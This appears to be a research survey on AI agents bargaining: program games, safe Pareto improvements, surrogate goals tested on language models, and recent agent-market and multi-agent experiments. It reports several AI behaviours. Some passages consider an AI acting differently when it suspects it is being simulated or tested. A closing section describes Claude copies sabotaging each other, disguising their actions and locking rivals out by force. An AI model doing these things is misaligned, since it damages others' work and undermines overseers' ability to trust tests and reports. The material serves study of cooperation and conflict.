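Conditional strategies did best. Two other models matched at least 78 of the 81 decisions. The coalition and Chivalry strategies both reward cooperation and punish selfishness, but they take from each other. The coalition punishes people who always share, because they support the selfish, while Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from those sharers. When Glass simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, about 80% of the starting populations ended with the coalition's norm and 20% with Chivalry's. Both outcomes were almost fully cooperative, so it mattered little which norm won.

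Mirror's deeper problem is that when it meets a copy of itself, the rule "share if you would share with me" is consistent with both agents sharing and with both taking. The text of the strategy doesn't determine which. The model acting as judge in effect selected the sharing equilibrium, because it read the strategy as cooperative in spirit, like tit for tat. Two real agents would have no common judge unless they agreed on one, and each might read an ambiguous strategy in its own favour.

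The game also guarantees that every player acts on its published strategy, because the judge works directly from the text. Real agents would have to prove this to each other.

### What it would take to read a neural network

To rely on another agent's code, an agent needs to know that the code it sees is the code that will run, and what that code will do. Both are manageable for a short program, because the two sides can have a trusted machine run it, and they can read it, test it or prove things about it.

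A language model's bargaining policy is not written out in a short program. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that such models have hundreds of billions of parameters and developers often add filters and hidden instructions. The other side would have to check the instructions, tools and stored memories as well as the weights, since a change to any of them could change the agent's behaviour. It would also need assurance that nobody would alter them before the deal was complete.

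Simulation requires less understanding but more access, since one side would have to hand over its model or let a trusted third party run it. Oesterheld's method would then need a chain of model runs for each decision. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, or it could cooperate there and defect in the real negotiation. Glass raises the same concern about tests in general, because an AI may be optimizing for how it appears in them.

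The agents could avoid some of this by letting a model write a short program that makes the decision, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents did. A smart contract that held both sides' money could enforce the result without anyone having to understand the models. But the contract controls only what the agents put into it. If Alice's program commits her not to run the advertisements, Bob still has to know that she won't buy them some other way.

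## Can agents keep a failed negotiation from being ruinous?

Agents that can read each other's programs may still make incompatible demands. Some researchers look for ways to make these clashes less destructive, rather than trying to prevent every one. One approach is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

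### Changing the game that delegates play

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to an expert commission whose judgment it trusts more than its own. Each commission chooses whether to demand or yield the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country will invade an unarmed one, so raising an army is better whatever the other side does. Both countries therefore arm, and if both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

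The countries could instead tell their commissions not to raise an army, and to treat a clash between unarmed countries as if it were as bad as a war. These are the payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

| Choices | Payoffs with armies (the default) | Payoffs in the new instructions | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
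| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions see the same figures as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a harmless dispute replaces the war. For example, if each commission demands the desert one time in four, they clash one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know these odds, because the new instructions leave neither worse off in any row of the table.

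The argument depends on two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that they ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption could fail if a commission cared about more than its instructions, because it might then demand the desert more often if it knew that no war could follow.

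Each country's instructions also have to depend on the other's, because otherwise one country could send an army against its unarmed neighbour and gain 5. Each country can therefore give instructions to play the new game if the other side's instructions are identical, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that conditional instructions like these can make any safe Pareto improvement an equilibrium, as long as each side's default payoff is at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

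The countries can accept the new instructions without agreeing on who should get the desert. Suppose each is confident that its own commission would win the desert, for a payoff of 2. No division would satisfy both, because their payoffs can add up to at most 2. But both can accept the new instructions, since each can still expect its 2. Yudkowsky's rule for refusing unfair offers, by contrast, works well only if the two sides have similar ideas of fairness.

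The new instructions need not change either side's bargaining power, because the commissions make the same demands as often as before. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, considers this an important advantage. Other ways of reducing conflict could lead an agent to demand less, which makes it easier to exploit, or to demand more, which makes clashes more likely.

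Sometimes one side can make the change alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two players' robots choose between two projects and share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot has an incentive to steal the resource, so the second guards it, which slows both down. The first player can commit its robot not to steal, which makes guarding pointless. But this might also change which project the robots choose, so the player tells its robot to value the projects as if the stealing and guarding were still going on.

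### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose that agents bargain as they would have anyway, but carry out an agreed fallback if their demands clash. They build this into programs that can read each other. Each program does the following:

1. It checks whether the other program is also willing to renegotiate. If not, it follows its original strategy.
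2. It works out what would happen if both programs followed their original strategies.
3. If the result would be a clash, it compares the fallback it proposes with the other program's.
4. If the proposals match, it carries out the fallback. Otherwise, it follows its original strategy and the clash goes ahead.

In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. If both renegotiate, they make the same demands, but each proposes that if the talks fail, they try to seize power without doomsday devices. They still end up in conflict, but both prefer this conflict to the original one.

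The fallback could also be a simulated war whose result both sides honour. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia dispute a territory worth 100. Aliceland has a 70% chance of winning a war over it, and each country would lose 50 by fighting. On average, a real war is worth 20 to Aliceland and −20 to Bobbesia. If they instead hold a lottery that gives Aliceland a 70% chance of getting the territory, they get 70 and 30 on average. Each is better off by 50 than if they fought, and the stronger country keeps its advantage. Single combat between champions is an imperfect historical precedent.

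### When both sides lock in a demand for 60%

Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand. Promising to back down after a clash might not help, because it can invite higher demands.

Suppose two AIs each demand 60% of a resource worth 100, and in a conflict each would lose 50 and gain nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a program that, if both AIs use it, leaves each at least as well off as if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. They show that, under certain assumptions, neither AI expects to lose by using this program. Here, if both used it, each would get at least 40 instead of losing 50.

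Each program announces a set of fallbacks it would accept, and the two carry out one that is in both sets. Alice's set includes every outcome in which Bob gets 40 and she gets between 40 and 60. Bob's set includes every outcome in which Alice gets 40 and he gets between 40 and 60. The only outcome in both sets is 40 each. Bob has no reason to provoke a clash, because he could get the same 40 by accepting Alice's demand.

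Each program's set of fallbacks has to depend on the other program. Suppose Bob would have accepted a fallback that gave Alice 50 and him 30. If Alice's set always included a fallback of 40 each, the programs might choose that instead, and she would lose 10. So her program first works out what she would otherwise get, then adds only fallbacks that are at least as good for her.

The result resembles Armstrong's suggestion that each side should get what the other thinks it deserves. Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal can guarantee the same minimum, but Macé and colleagues point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that he did not prove that each agent would choose to take part.

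If the two AIs get 40 each, they waste 20 of the resource, whereas a conflict would leave them 200 worse off in total than an agreement. They might do better by splitting the resource equally, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Alice may believe that Bob will almost certainly accept a fallback that gives her 60 and him 40. She then has no reason to offer him more than 40, and Bob may believe the same about her.

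The figure of 40% also depends on which agreements are possible. The theorem guarantees each agent what it would get from the efficient agreement it likes least, where an agreement is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. If neither AI can get more than 60 in any agreement, the least either can get from an efficient one is 40. But if they could divide the resource in any way, the efficient agreement Alice likes least gives everything to Bob, so the theorem guarantees her only 0.

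| Efficient agreements available | Each side's payoff from conflict | Each side's guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Each side gets between 40 and 60 | −50 | 40 |
| Any division of 100 | −50 | 0 |

The guarantee is therefore most valuable when conflict would be far worse than surrender. If two powers would each rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the guarantee rules out annihilation. It is worth little to an AI that considers giving up all its power nearly as bad as being destroyed.

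### Why an agent might still decline

A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone at least as well off once all have adopted it, but an agent may still have reasons not to offer one. Most obviously, the other side might demand more once a failed negotiation would do little harm.

Suppose Alice can either lock in a demand for 60 or accept 40 for certain. If she would lose 50 in a clash, the demand is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of a clash is below 2/11, or about 18%. If Bob offers a fallback that gives her 40 after a clash, she loses nothing by making the demand, however likely a clash is. Bob may then regret the offer, because without it Alice might have accepted 40 and left him with 60.

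The other side might also refuse to take part, and bargain harder against anyone who does. Or both sides might want a fallback but insist on different ones. For example, Aliceland might accept only a lottery that gives it a 70% chance of winning, while Bobbesia insists on 50%. The original bargaining problem then recurs as a dispute over which fallback to use. The sets of fallbacks partly solve this, because they guarantee a minimum even when the two sides prefer different improvements.

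An agent can reassure the other side by showing that its demands don't depend on the fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two ways to make this precise:

- **Participation independence:** the agent demands the same as it would have if the other side had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent demands the same as it would have if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

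An agent can have the first property without the second. Suppose it expects the other side to accept a fallback, so it writes a program that demands 60% whether or not the other side does. Had it known the other side would refuse, it would have demanded only 50%. If the other side refuses and demands 50% itself, the two end up in a real conflict that the lower demand would have avoided.

Participation independence is useful because it lets the other side agree to the fallback without weakening its bargaining position. The case for foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers consider it important. It would ensure that giving an AI a fallback does not make it more likely to fight agents that refuse to use one.

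Neither property protects an agent from an opponent that refuses to renegotiate and bargains harder against agents that are willing to. The theorem therefore needs two assumptions about what agents believe. Each agent must be certain that if renegotiation fails, its opponent will act just as it would have against the agent's original strategy. Each must also be certain that if it adds the fallbacks described above, its opponent will either not respond or only add similar ones.

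These beliefs are reasonable if the other side examines the offer closely. Alice's extra fallbacks never give Bob more than he would get by conceding, and he would lose them by bargaining harder. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent might avoid looking closely, for fear that others would exploit whatever it learned, and might then demand more from anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements. The organization also found that the published program is too generous, because it offers a fallback to any agent that uses the same kind of program, even one that has become more aggressive. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but nobody has confirmed it formally.

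The theorem also assumes that agents can read each other's programs perfectly, know each other's payoffs and commit independently of each other. An AI finished in June that has spent months studying one finished in January would not be committing independently. Unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the main argument doesn't need independence, but this still has to be checked in detail. The theorem shows only that agents lose nothing by adding the fallbacks, so it also has to assume that indifferent agents will add them.

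### Promises that outsiders can check

Oesterheld and Conitzer's original scheme requires each country to know that the other's commission follows its new instructions. This is hard to verify if the decision takes place in people's heads or inside a neural network. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards just by watching what the parties do. Courts could enforce such promises, and a party that broke one could lose its reputation.

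In one example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each normally claims only the disputed part, by sending its navy or making an announcement. They could instead play a token game, in which each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper. They then reveal the papers and do what they had promised for that pair of choices.

| Choices | Normal payoffs | Token game payoffs |
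|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First chooses navy, second announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First chooses announcement, second navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The token game has the same structure as the original, because each payoff is 0.6 times the normal one plus 2. The countries should therefore make the same choices, and neither ever does worse. (The paper gives −5.5 for the last row, but its own formula gives −4.)

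The extra value comes from an arrangement that neither country would normally choose, in which both claim the whole seaway. If one claims it with its navy and the other by announcement, they get 8 and −1. When only one country writes "navy", a lottery gives that country the 8 two times in three, so they average 5 and 2. When both write "navy", they could toss a coin to decide whether to fight or make announcements, so they would go to war only half the time.

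*Promises Made, Promises Kept* also considers promises not to use certain options, which it calls disarmament. There is probably no efficient method for deciding in general whether such a promise could produce a safe Pareto improvement, but there is an efficient method for token games that use lotteries.

### How often do such improvements exist?

Many games have no safe Pareto improvement if the players can only choose actions. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers players who can also pay each other, destroy some of their own gains or make deals with outsiders.

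One of their examples is a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 9 in a crash and every other outcome is worth 6 to the two drivers combined. Payments between the drivers can't help, because they can't increase this total. But the drivers could play a token game and sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both choose the "go straight" token. If both did choose it, they would both swerve, earn 6 between them and pay the outsider 24. Their combined loss would be 18, the same as in a crash, so their reasons for choosing each token would not change.

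If each driver goes straight one time in six, the contract pays out one time in 36 and is worth about 67 cents, counting each point as a dollar. The scheme works like insurance in reverse, since the drivers receive that money at the start, keep it whatever happens, and pay when things go badly. It works only if they can afford the payment and the buyer can't influence how they play.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Safe Pareto improvements existed much more often with the new methods than with earlier ones, and combining token games with payments helped most. If the players also ignored options that a random mix of others would always beat, improvements became 11% to 53% more common, depending on the method. However, random payoffs may not resemble those in real disputes. Payments also tended to make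 it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because they let the players argue over how to divide the gains.

It is sometimes possible to tell that one game is better than another without knowing how either would be played. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers someone who has to choose which game others will play and knows only how the outcomes of different games correspond. In the paper's example, one version of Chicken has an extra option that nobody would use. Removing that option and rescaling the payoffs produces a second version, in which every outcome is better for both players than the corresponding outcome in the first. The second version is therefore the better choice.

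Simple step-by-step reasoning can efficiently find every such conclusion under natural assumptions about how games correspond, like those about the commissions. There is probably no efficient way to find them all for arbitrary assumptions.

### How early decisions could rule these methods out

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it is not confident enough to stop studying the question. Its 2026 research agenda focuses on how AIs or people could accidentally lose this option, either by making the incompatible commitments mentioned earlier or by removing other agents' reasons to take part.

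For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what matters. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans, and describes the added risk as minimal. But the developer would have to ensure that the AI could not trigger the exception by cutting off contact itself.

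The organization plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether they understand safe Pareto improvements when given an explanation. In its researchers' experience, models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject. It also plans to argue in writing that AI companies should keep safe Pareto improvements possible where this takes little effort. It recognizes that such efforts could backfire, for instance by making AIs delay commitments that would have helped.

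Waiting can be risky. A developer who acts too late could lose the option if an agent is harder to persuade to take part once the other has committed. Surrogate goals may also work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first, expecting a surrogate goal to absorb any threats, has less reason to keep those demands modest.

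## Can a threat be redirected to something nobody values?

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent in the hope that others will threaten this goal instead of something the principal values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* introduced the term in 2017. In its example, a woman who fears for her life makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere. She may still pay, but if she refuses, the extortionist carries out the threat by making a useless sphere instead of killing her.

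### Burning money instead of buying advertisements

Oesterheld and colleagues apply the idea to Alice's threat to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money unless he leaves the market. With the figures used earlier, the payoffs are:

| | Alice | Bob |
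|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives in to either threat** | $300 | −$60 |
| **Agent refuses, Alice runs the advertisements** | −$100 | −$200 |
| **Agent refuses, Alice burns the money** | −$100 | $0 |

If Bob's agent gives in half the time, Alice gains $100 on average from either threat. Bob loses $130 on average when she threatens to advertise and $30 when she threatens to burn money. He loses $60 whenever his agent gives in to either threat, so the surrogate goal protects him only when the agent refuses.

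If Bob adopted a policy of refusing all threats, Alice would lose her income from them, and Baumann worries that threateners might punish agents for adopting such policies. Alice has no such reason to object to a surrogate goal. With a surrogate goal, Bob also doesn't need to estimate how likely Alice is to threaten him, which he would have to do if he wanted to pay her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

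If the agent treats both threats exactly alike, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money and might still threaten to advertise. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats to advertise, but this could hurt him if Alice had never heard of surrogate goals and made that threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper to carry out instead. If the agent responds to a threat to burn $95 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements, threatening to burn money saves Alice $5 whenever the agent refuses.

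Baumann also considers a surrogate goal of preventing something the principal would welcome. For example, Alice might threaten to give $100 to Bob's favourite charity. Baumann thinks this version is especially fragile, because the agent would have to oppose the donation only when it was made as a threat.

### What a surrogate goal needs

Threatening the surrogate has to be as expensive and risky for the threatener as making the original threat. This is hard to arrange with a platinum sphere, because the price of platinum changes and because death threats are illegal while making spheres is not. Baumann therefore suggests a rule that picks a suitable surrogate for each situation. Burning money comes close to this, since the amount can be set to match the expense and risk of the original threat.

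But anyone can threaten to burn money, including people who have no way to hurt Bob. If his agent gave in to all of them, Bob would attract threats he otherwise wouldn't receive. The agent therefore has to judge how much harm the threatener could have done with the same money. If a stranger could not have hurt Bob with $100, the agent should give them nothing for threatening to burn it.

Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about the burnt money. If she doubts it, she will threaten to advertise instead. Bob will then be no worse off than without a surrogate goal, as long as his agent responds to that threat as before. Baumann notes that an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to keep it secret, since nobody can threaten a goal they don't know about. It is therefore easier to announce the goal before adopting it. Developers could also build the goal in from the start and let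 others inspect or simulate the agent.

Finally, the agent should ignore the surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it. Bob doesn't want his agent to spend his money campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The goal could concern something that almost never happens, like the sphere, or become active only when the agent receives a threat. In the second case, the agent has to distinguish threats from offers of trade, which is difficult for the reasons given earlier.

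*Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that this makes the goal harder to believe in, because observers often infer what an agent values from what it does. An agent that takes great care to avoid being destroyed evidently values survival, but one that ignores burning money until somebody threatens to burn some gives no such evidence of caring about it. The agent could prove its concern by spending resources on preventing fires, but that would be a waste from Bob's point of view. Making the agent's goals directly visible would avoid the problem.

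Alice might also threaten to do both at once. If the agent cared only about the first $100 she burned, she could increase the pressure only by adding the advertisements. Baumann recommends a surrogate goal with no upper limit, so that a threatener who wants to increase the pressure can threaten to burn more money or make a bigger sphere.

### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt the goal of preventing a threatener from burning money. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which people then checked and often corrected. Each scenario has three versions. In an example from the instructions for writing them, an airline wants an airport to reduce its landing fees by $30,000. It can make one of these threats:

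- **Ordinary threat:** it will cancel a route, which would cost the airline $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million.
- **Surrogate threat:** it will burn $100,000 of its own money.
- **Pointless threat:** it will spend $100,000 on cutting up pineapples.

A model with the surrogate goal should respond to the first two in the same way and ignore the third.

In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore harmless ones. They collected 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in.

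They then compared four methods:

1. **A simple prompt** explains surrogate goals and tells the model to treat a threat to burn $1,000 exactly like a threat to spend $1,000 on harming the user. It also includes labelled examples of threats that do and do not count.
2. **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on 69 of the scenarios and tests it on the other 32. In one version, the model learns to answer each surrogate threat with the answers it had given to the ordinary threat.
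3. **A three-step procedure** first asks the model whether somebody is threatening to burn their own money. If so, a second request asks it to rewrite the scenario with an ordinary threat. A third request, which doesn't mention surrogate goals, asks for a response to the rewritten scenario.
4. **The three-step procedure with a fine-tuned translator** is the same, except that the model that rewrites the threats has practised on 71 scenarios. The researchers tested it on the other 30.

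The researchers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared.

The main measure is based on the difference between how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat after the change and how often it gave in to the ordinary threat before. The researchers squared this difference for each scenario and averaged the results. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a probability, the researchers also subtracted the expected sampling error, which made some of the estimates negative.

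They measured side effects too. One test used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, for example because of an accident. The results were:

| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three-step procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching responses to surrogate and ordinary threats** | Much worse than the others | Best | Close second |
| **Leaving responses to ordinary threats unchanged** | Poor | Very good | Very good |
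| **Ignoring pointless threats** | Varied between models | Generally good | Good |
| **Change in behaviour when money might burn without a threat** | Just over 5 points with step-by-step reasoning, over 10 without | About 9 points | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step procedure did better than the simple prompt, with or without the fine-tuned translator. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so it produced usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning worked better with GPT-3.5's own answers than with answers from the more powerful GPT-4.

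Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. Claude 3 Opus did much worse with the simple prompt, apparently because it refused more questions. The simple prompt did not lower GPT-4's scores on the ability tests, but it made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality.

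Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects. If the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the original text and responds as it normally would.

### How close is close enough?

A small difference in how often the agent gives in to each kind of threat can change which one a threatener makes. In the example with Alice and Bob, each percentage point in the chance that the agent gives in is worth $4 to Alice. If it gives in to advertising threats 50% of the time but to burning threats only 47% of the time, she expects $100 from the first and $88 from the second, so she threatens to advertise. To make up for this, the agent would have to respond to a threat to burn about $77 as it now does to a threat to burn $100.

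The experiment's main measure also counts giving in too rarely to surrogate threats and giving in too often as equal errors. If a model does the first in some situations and the second in others, a threatener who knows this can use the ordinary threat where the model gives in too rarely to the surrogate, and the surrogate threat where it gives in too often. The principal would then suffer the original harm in some cases and make extra concessions in others. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future experiments could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

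The models also allowed only two choices, giving in or not. In practice, Bob's agent might respond to hostile advertisements by running favourable ones, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. An ordinary threat can also draw in a third party whom the surrogate threat would not affect. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* also describes a fight in which a punch might end the victim's resistance by knocking them unconscious, while a light tap on the chest can't, even if the victim has learned to dread it.

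### Would the threatener switch targets?

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much she would lose by carrying out each threat, for example through damage to her reputation. Suppose Alice knows, but Bob doesn't, that the advertisements would cost her only $60 because a friend owns the local newspaper. Burning $100 is then the more expensive threat, so she threatens to advertise.

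Bob could allow for this by having his agent respond to a threat to burn $60 as if it were a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. But rivals without a friend at the newspaper could use the cheaper threat too. They would profit from threatening Bob if his agent gave in more than one time in six, instead of one time in four. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes this as a trade-off, since the more generous Bob is to threateners, the more reliably he diverts their threats and the more he loses to extortion.

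In another of Baumann's examples, an extortionist's threat to kill someone also puts pressure on her relatives. If the family members all have different surrogate goals, no single surrogate threat affects all of them, and the extortionist may go back to threatening her life. The family would need surrogate goals that overlap as much as their real ones do, but each member might gain by choosing a different goal from the one the others expect.

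Threateners often don't study their targets individually. A person who claims to mind a tap on the chest more than a punch in the face will still get punched, because attackers know what people in general dislike. A surrogate goal may therefore work only if many agents adopt it together. This could be easier to arrange among AI agents than among people. For instance, a developer could give every copy of a widely used model the same surrogate goal.

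Even if a surrogate goal diverts every threat, it might attract more of them. If Bob's agent gives in half the time, each threat to advertise costs him $130 on average and each threat to burn money costs him $30. He is still better off with the surrogate goal unless it makes threats more than about 4.3 times as common.

### Would the target keep giving in?

A model that recognizes a surrogate threat may refuse more often because nobody will get hurt. The three-step procedure therefore hides the surrogate threat from the model that makes the final decision. If the first two steps worked perfectly, that model would respond exactly as it would to an ordinary threat.

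Bob has a similar temptation. Once refusing costs him nothing, he could override his agent or replace it with a tougher one. The game theorist Vojtěch Kovařík, a co-author of the work on simulation described earlier, analysed this problem with a story about bandits who ambush a merchant's caravan. The bandits can come armed or make the same demand unarmed, and the caravan has promised to respond to both in the same way. These are the payoffs, with the merchant's first:

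| Merchant's instructions to the caravan | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

At first, the bandits come armed, the caravan gives in and both sides get 3. If the bandits come unarmed and nothing else changes, both get 4. But the merchant can then get 9 by telling the caravan to resist. The bandits still do better unarmed when the caravan resists, so they end up with −1. The caravan still treats armed and unarmed demands alike, as it promised, but the merchant has changed its response to both from giving in to resisting.

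Bandits who foresee this and can visibly commit to carrying weapons will do so, and both sides will get 3 again. If they can earn 1 by farming, they might give up banditry instead. That seems good in the case of bandits, but Kovařík also considers replacing them with rangers who charge the caravan for keeping the forest free of monsters. If the rangers leave to farm, the merchant stops trading and gets 0, so both sides end up worse off than they started.

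Nobody has to plan this. If a merchant can choose only between always resisting and always giving in, resisting is the better choice whenever fewer than half of the bandits are armed. Merchants with tougher caravans would prosper, and others might copy them without thinking about surrogate goals.

One of Kovařík's readers replied that the bandits should accept only a stronger promise. The merchant would work out the best response in a world where bandits always came armed, and use that response even if they came unarmed. Under this promise the caravan keeps giving in and both sides get 4. Kovařík agreed this would solve the problem but didn't know how anyone could make such a promise, because a world without surrogate goals might differ from the real one in too many ways. He thought it might be more realistic for advanced AI systems. The promise resembles the foreknowledge independence described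 earlier, because the caravan responds as it would have if the merchant had known in advance that the bandits would come armed.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is investigating whether full delegation could help. If Bob gave an AI the surrogate goal and left all the bargaining to it, Alice might need to check only the AI's goals, not what it would have done if things had been different. The AI would also have no reason of its own to become tougher, since it would care about the burnt money as much as the advertisements. Bob would have to give up the power to overrule it, even when it paid $60 to stop a rival from burning her own money.

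Kovařík concluded that surrogate goals would help in some settings but would not prevent most threats from being carried out. His wild guess was a 75% chance that they would be just a new description of methods people already use, with similar benefits and limits. Two people who shout at each other instead of fighting may already be using something like a surrogate goal. Baumann tentatively suggests that strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books could also be surrogate goals, though nobody chose them for that purpose.

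### Can an AI keep a goal it was given for show?

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea but argued that the new goal would not be stable. Once an agent cares about platinum spheres, it has a reason to protect them from threats by adopting another surrogate goal. It might also want to stop caring about spheres, so that nobody could use them against it. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals, perhaps by valuing this for its own sake, though he admits that it is unclear how to implement this. He thinks the problem disappears for an agent that follows updateless decision theory. Such an agent keeps its original goals and takes threats against spheres seriously because that is part of the best policy.

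A rule that forbids an AI to change its goals would help keep a surrogate goal in place, but it could also prevent the AI from adopting one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's proposed exception for emergencies is one way to avoid this problem. Developers could also choose the surrogate goal before deployment, so that the AI never had to change its own values.

A third possibility is to leave the AI's goals alone and change only how it responds to threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent only needs to be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible ordinary one. The three-step procedure works this way when the same unmodified model carries out all three steps. Its weakness is that burning money matters because of the surrounding software, not the model, so a threatener would have to trust Bob to keep that software running once it starts costing him money.

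## How do present AI agents bargain, threaten and give way?

AI agents already haggle over real goods on people's behalf without supervision. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

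### When one side has the better model

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

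The same people offered the same goods in every run, so Anthropic could estimate what the better model was worth. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, so an item would sell for about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus. That is a quarter of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Some of the gap may come from Opus finding better opportunities, since the agents chose whom to deal with.

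The employees hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, and Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

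Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't clearly help. Sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less.

Nobody in this market could hurt anyone else, and an agent that turned down an offer lost only the deal, so the results are about haggling, not extortion. But they suggest that the owner of an agent that gives way too easily may not find out that it does, even after seeing what a better agent would have achieved.

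### Agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes another experiment, in which the agents could do each other real damage. Researchers asked three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs per model. They had seen similar behaviour in real use.

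All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the results into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent shut the others out.
- **Passivity:** all the agents but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when the time ran out.

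Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents realized that the others were following different instructions and were not hostile. They apologized, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

The 98% includes some runs in which one Mythos 5 agent won by force and then restored the others' access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at cooperating, and can use force sooner.

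Little of this was extortion in the strict sense, because the harm was useful in itself. Shutting out a rival let an agent finish its task whether or not the rival gave way. Some agents did give way, but in response to sabotage that was already happening.

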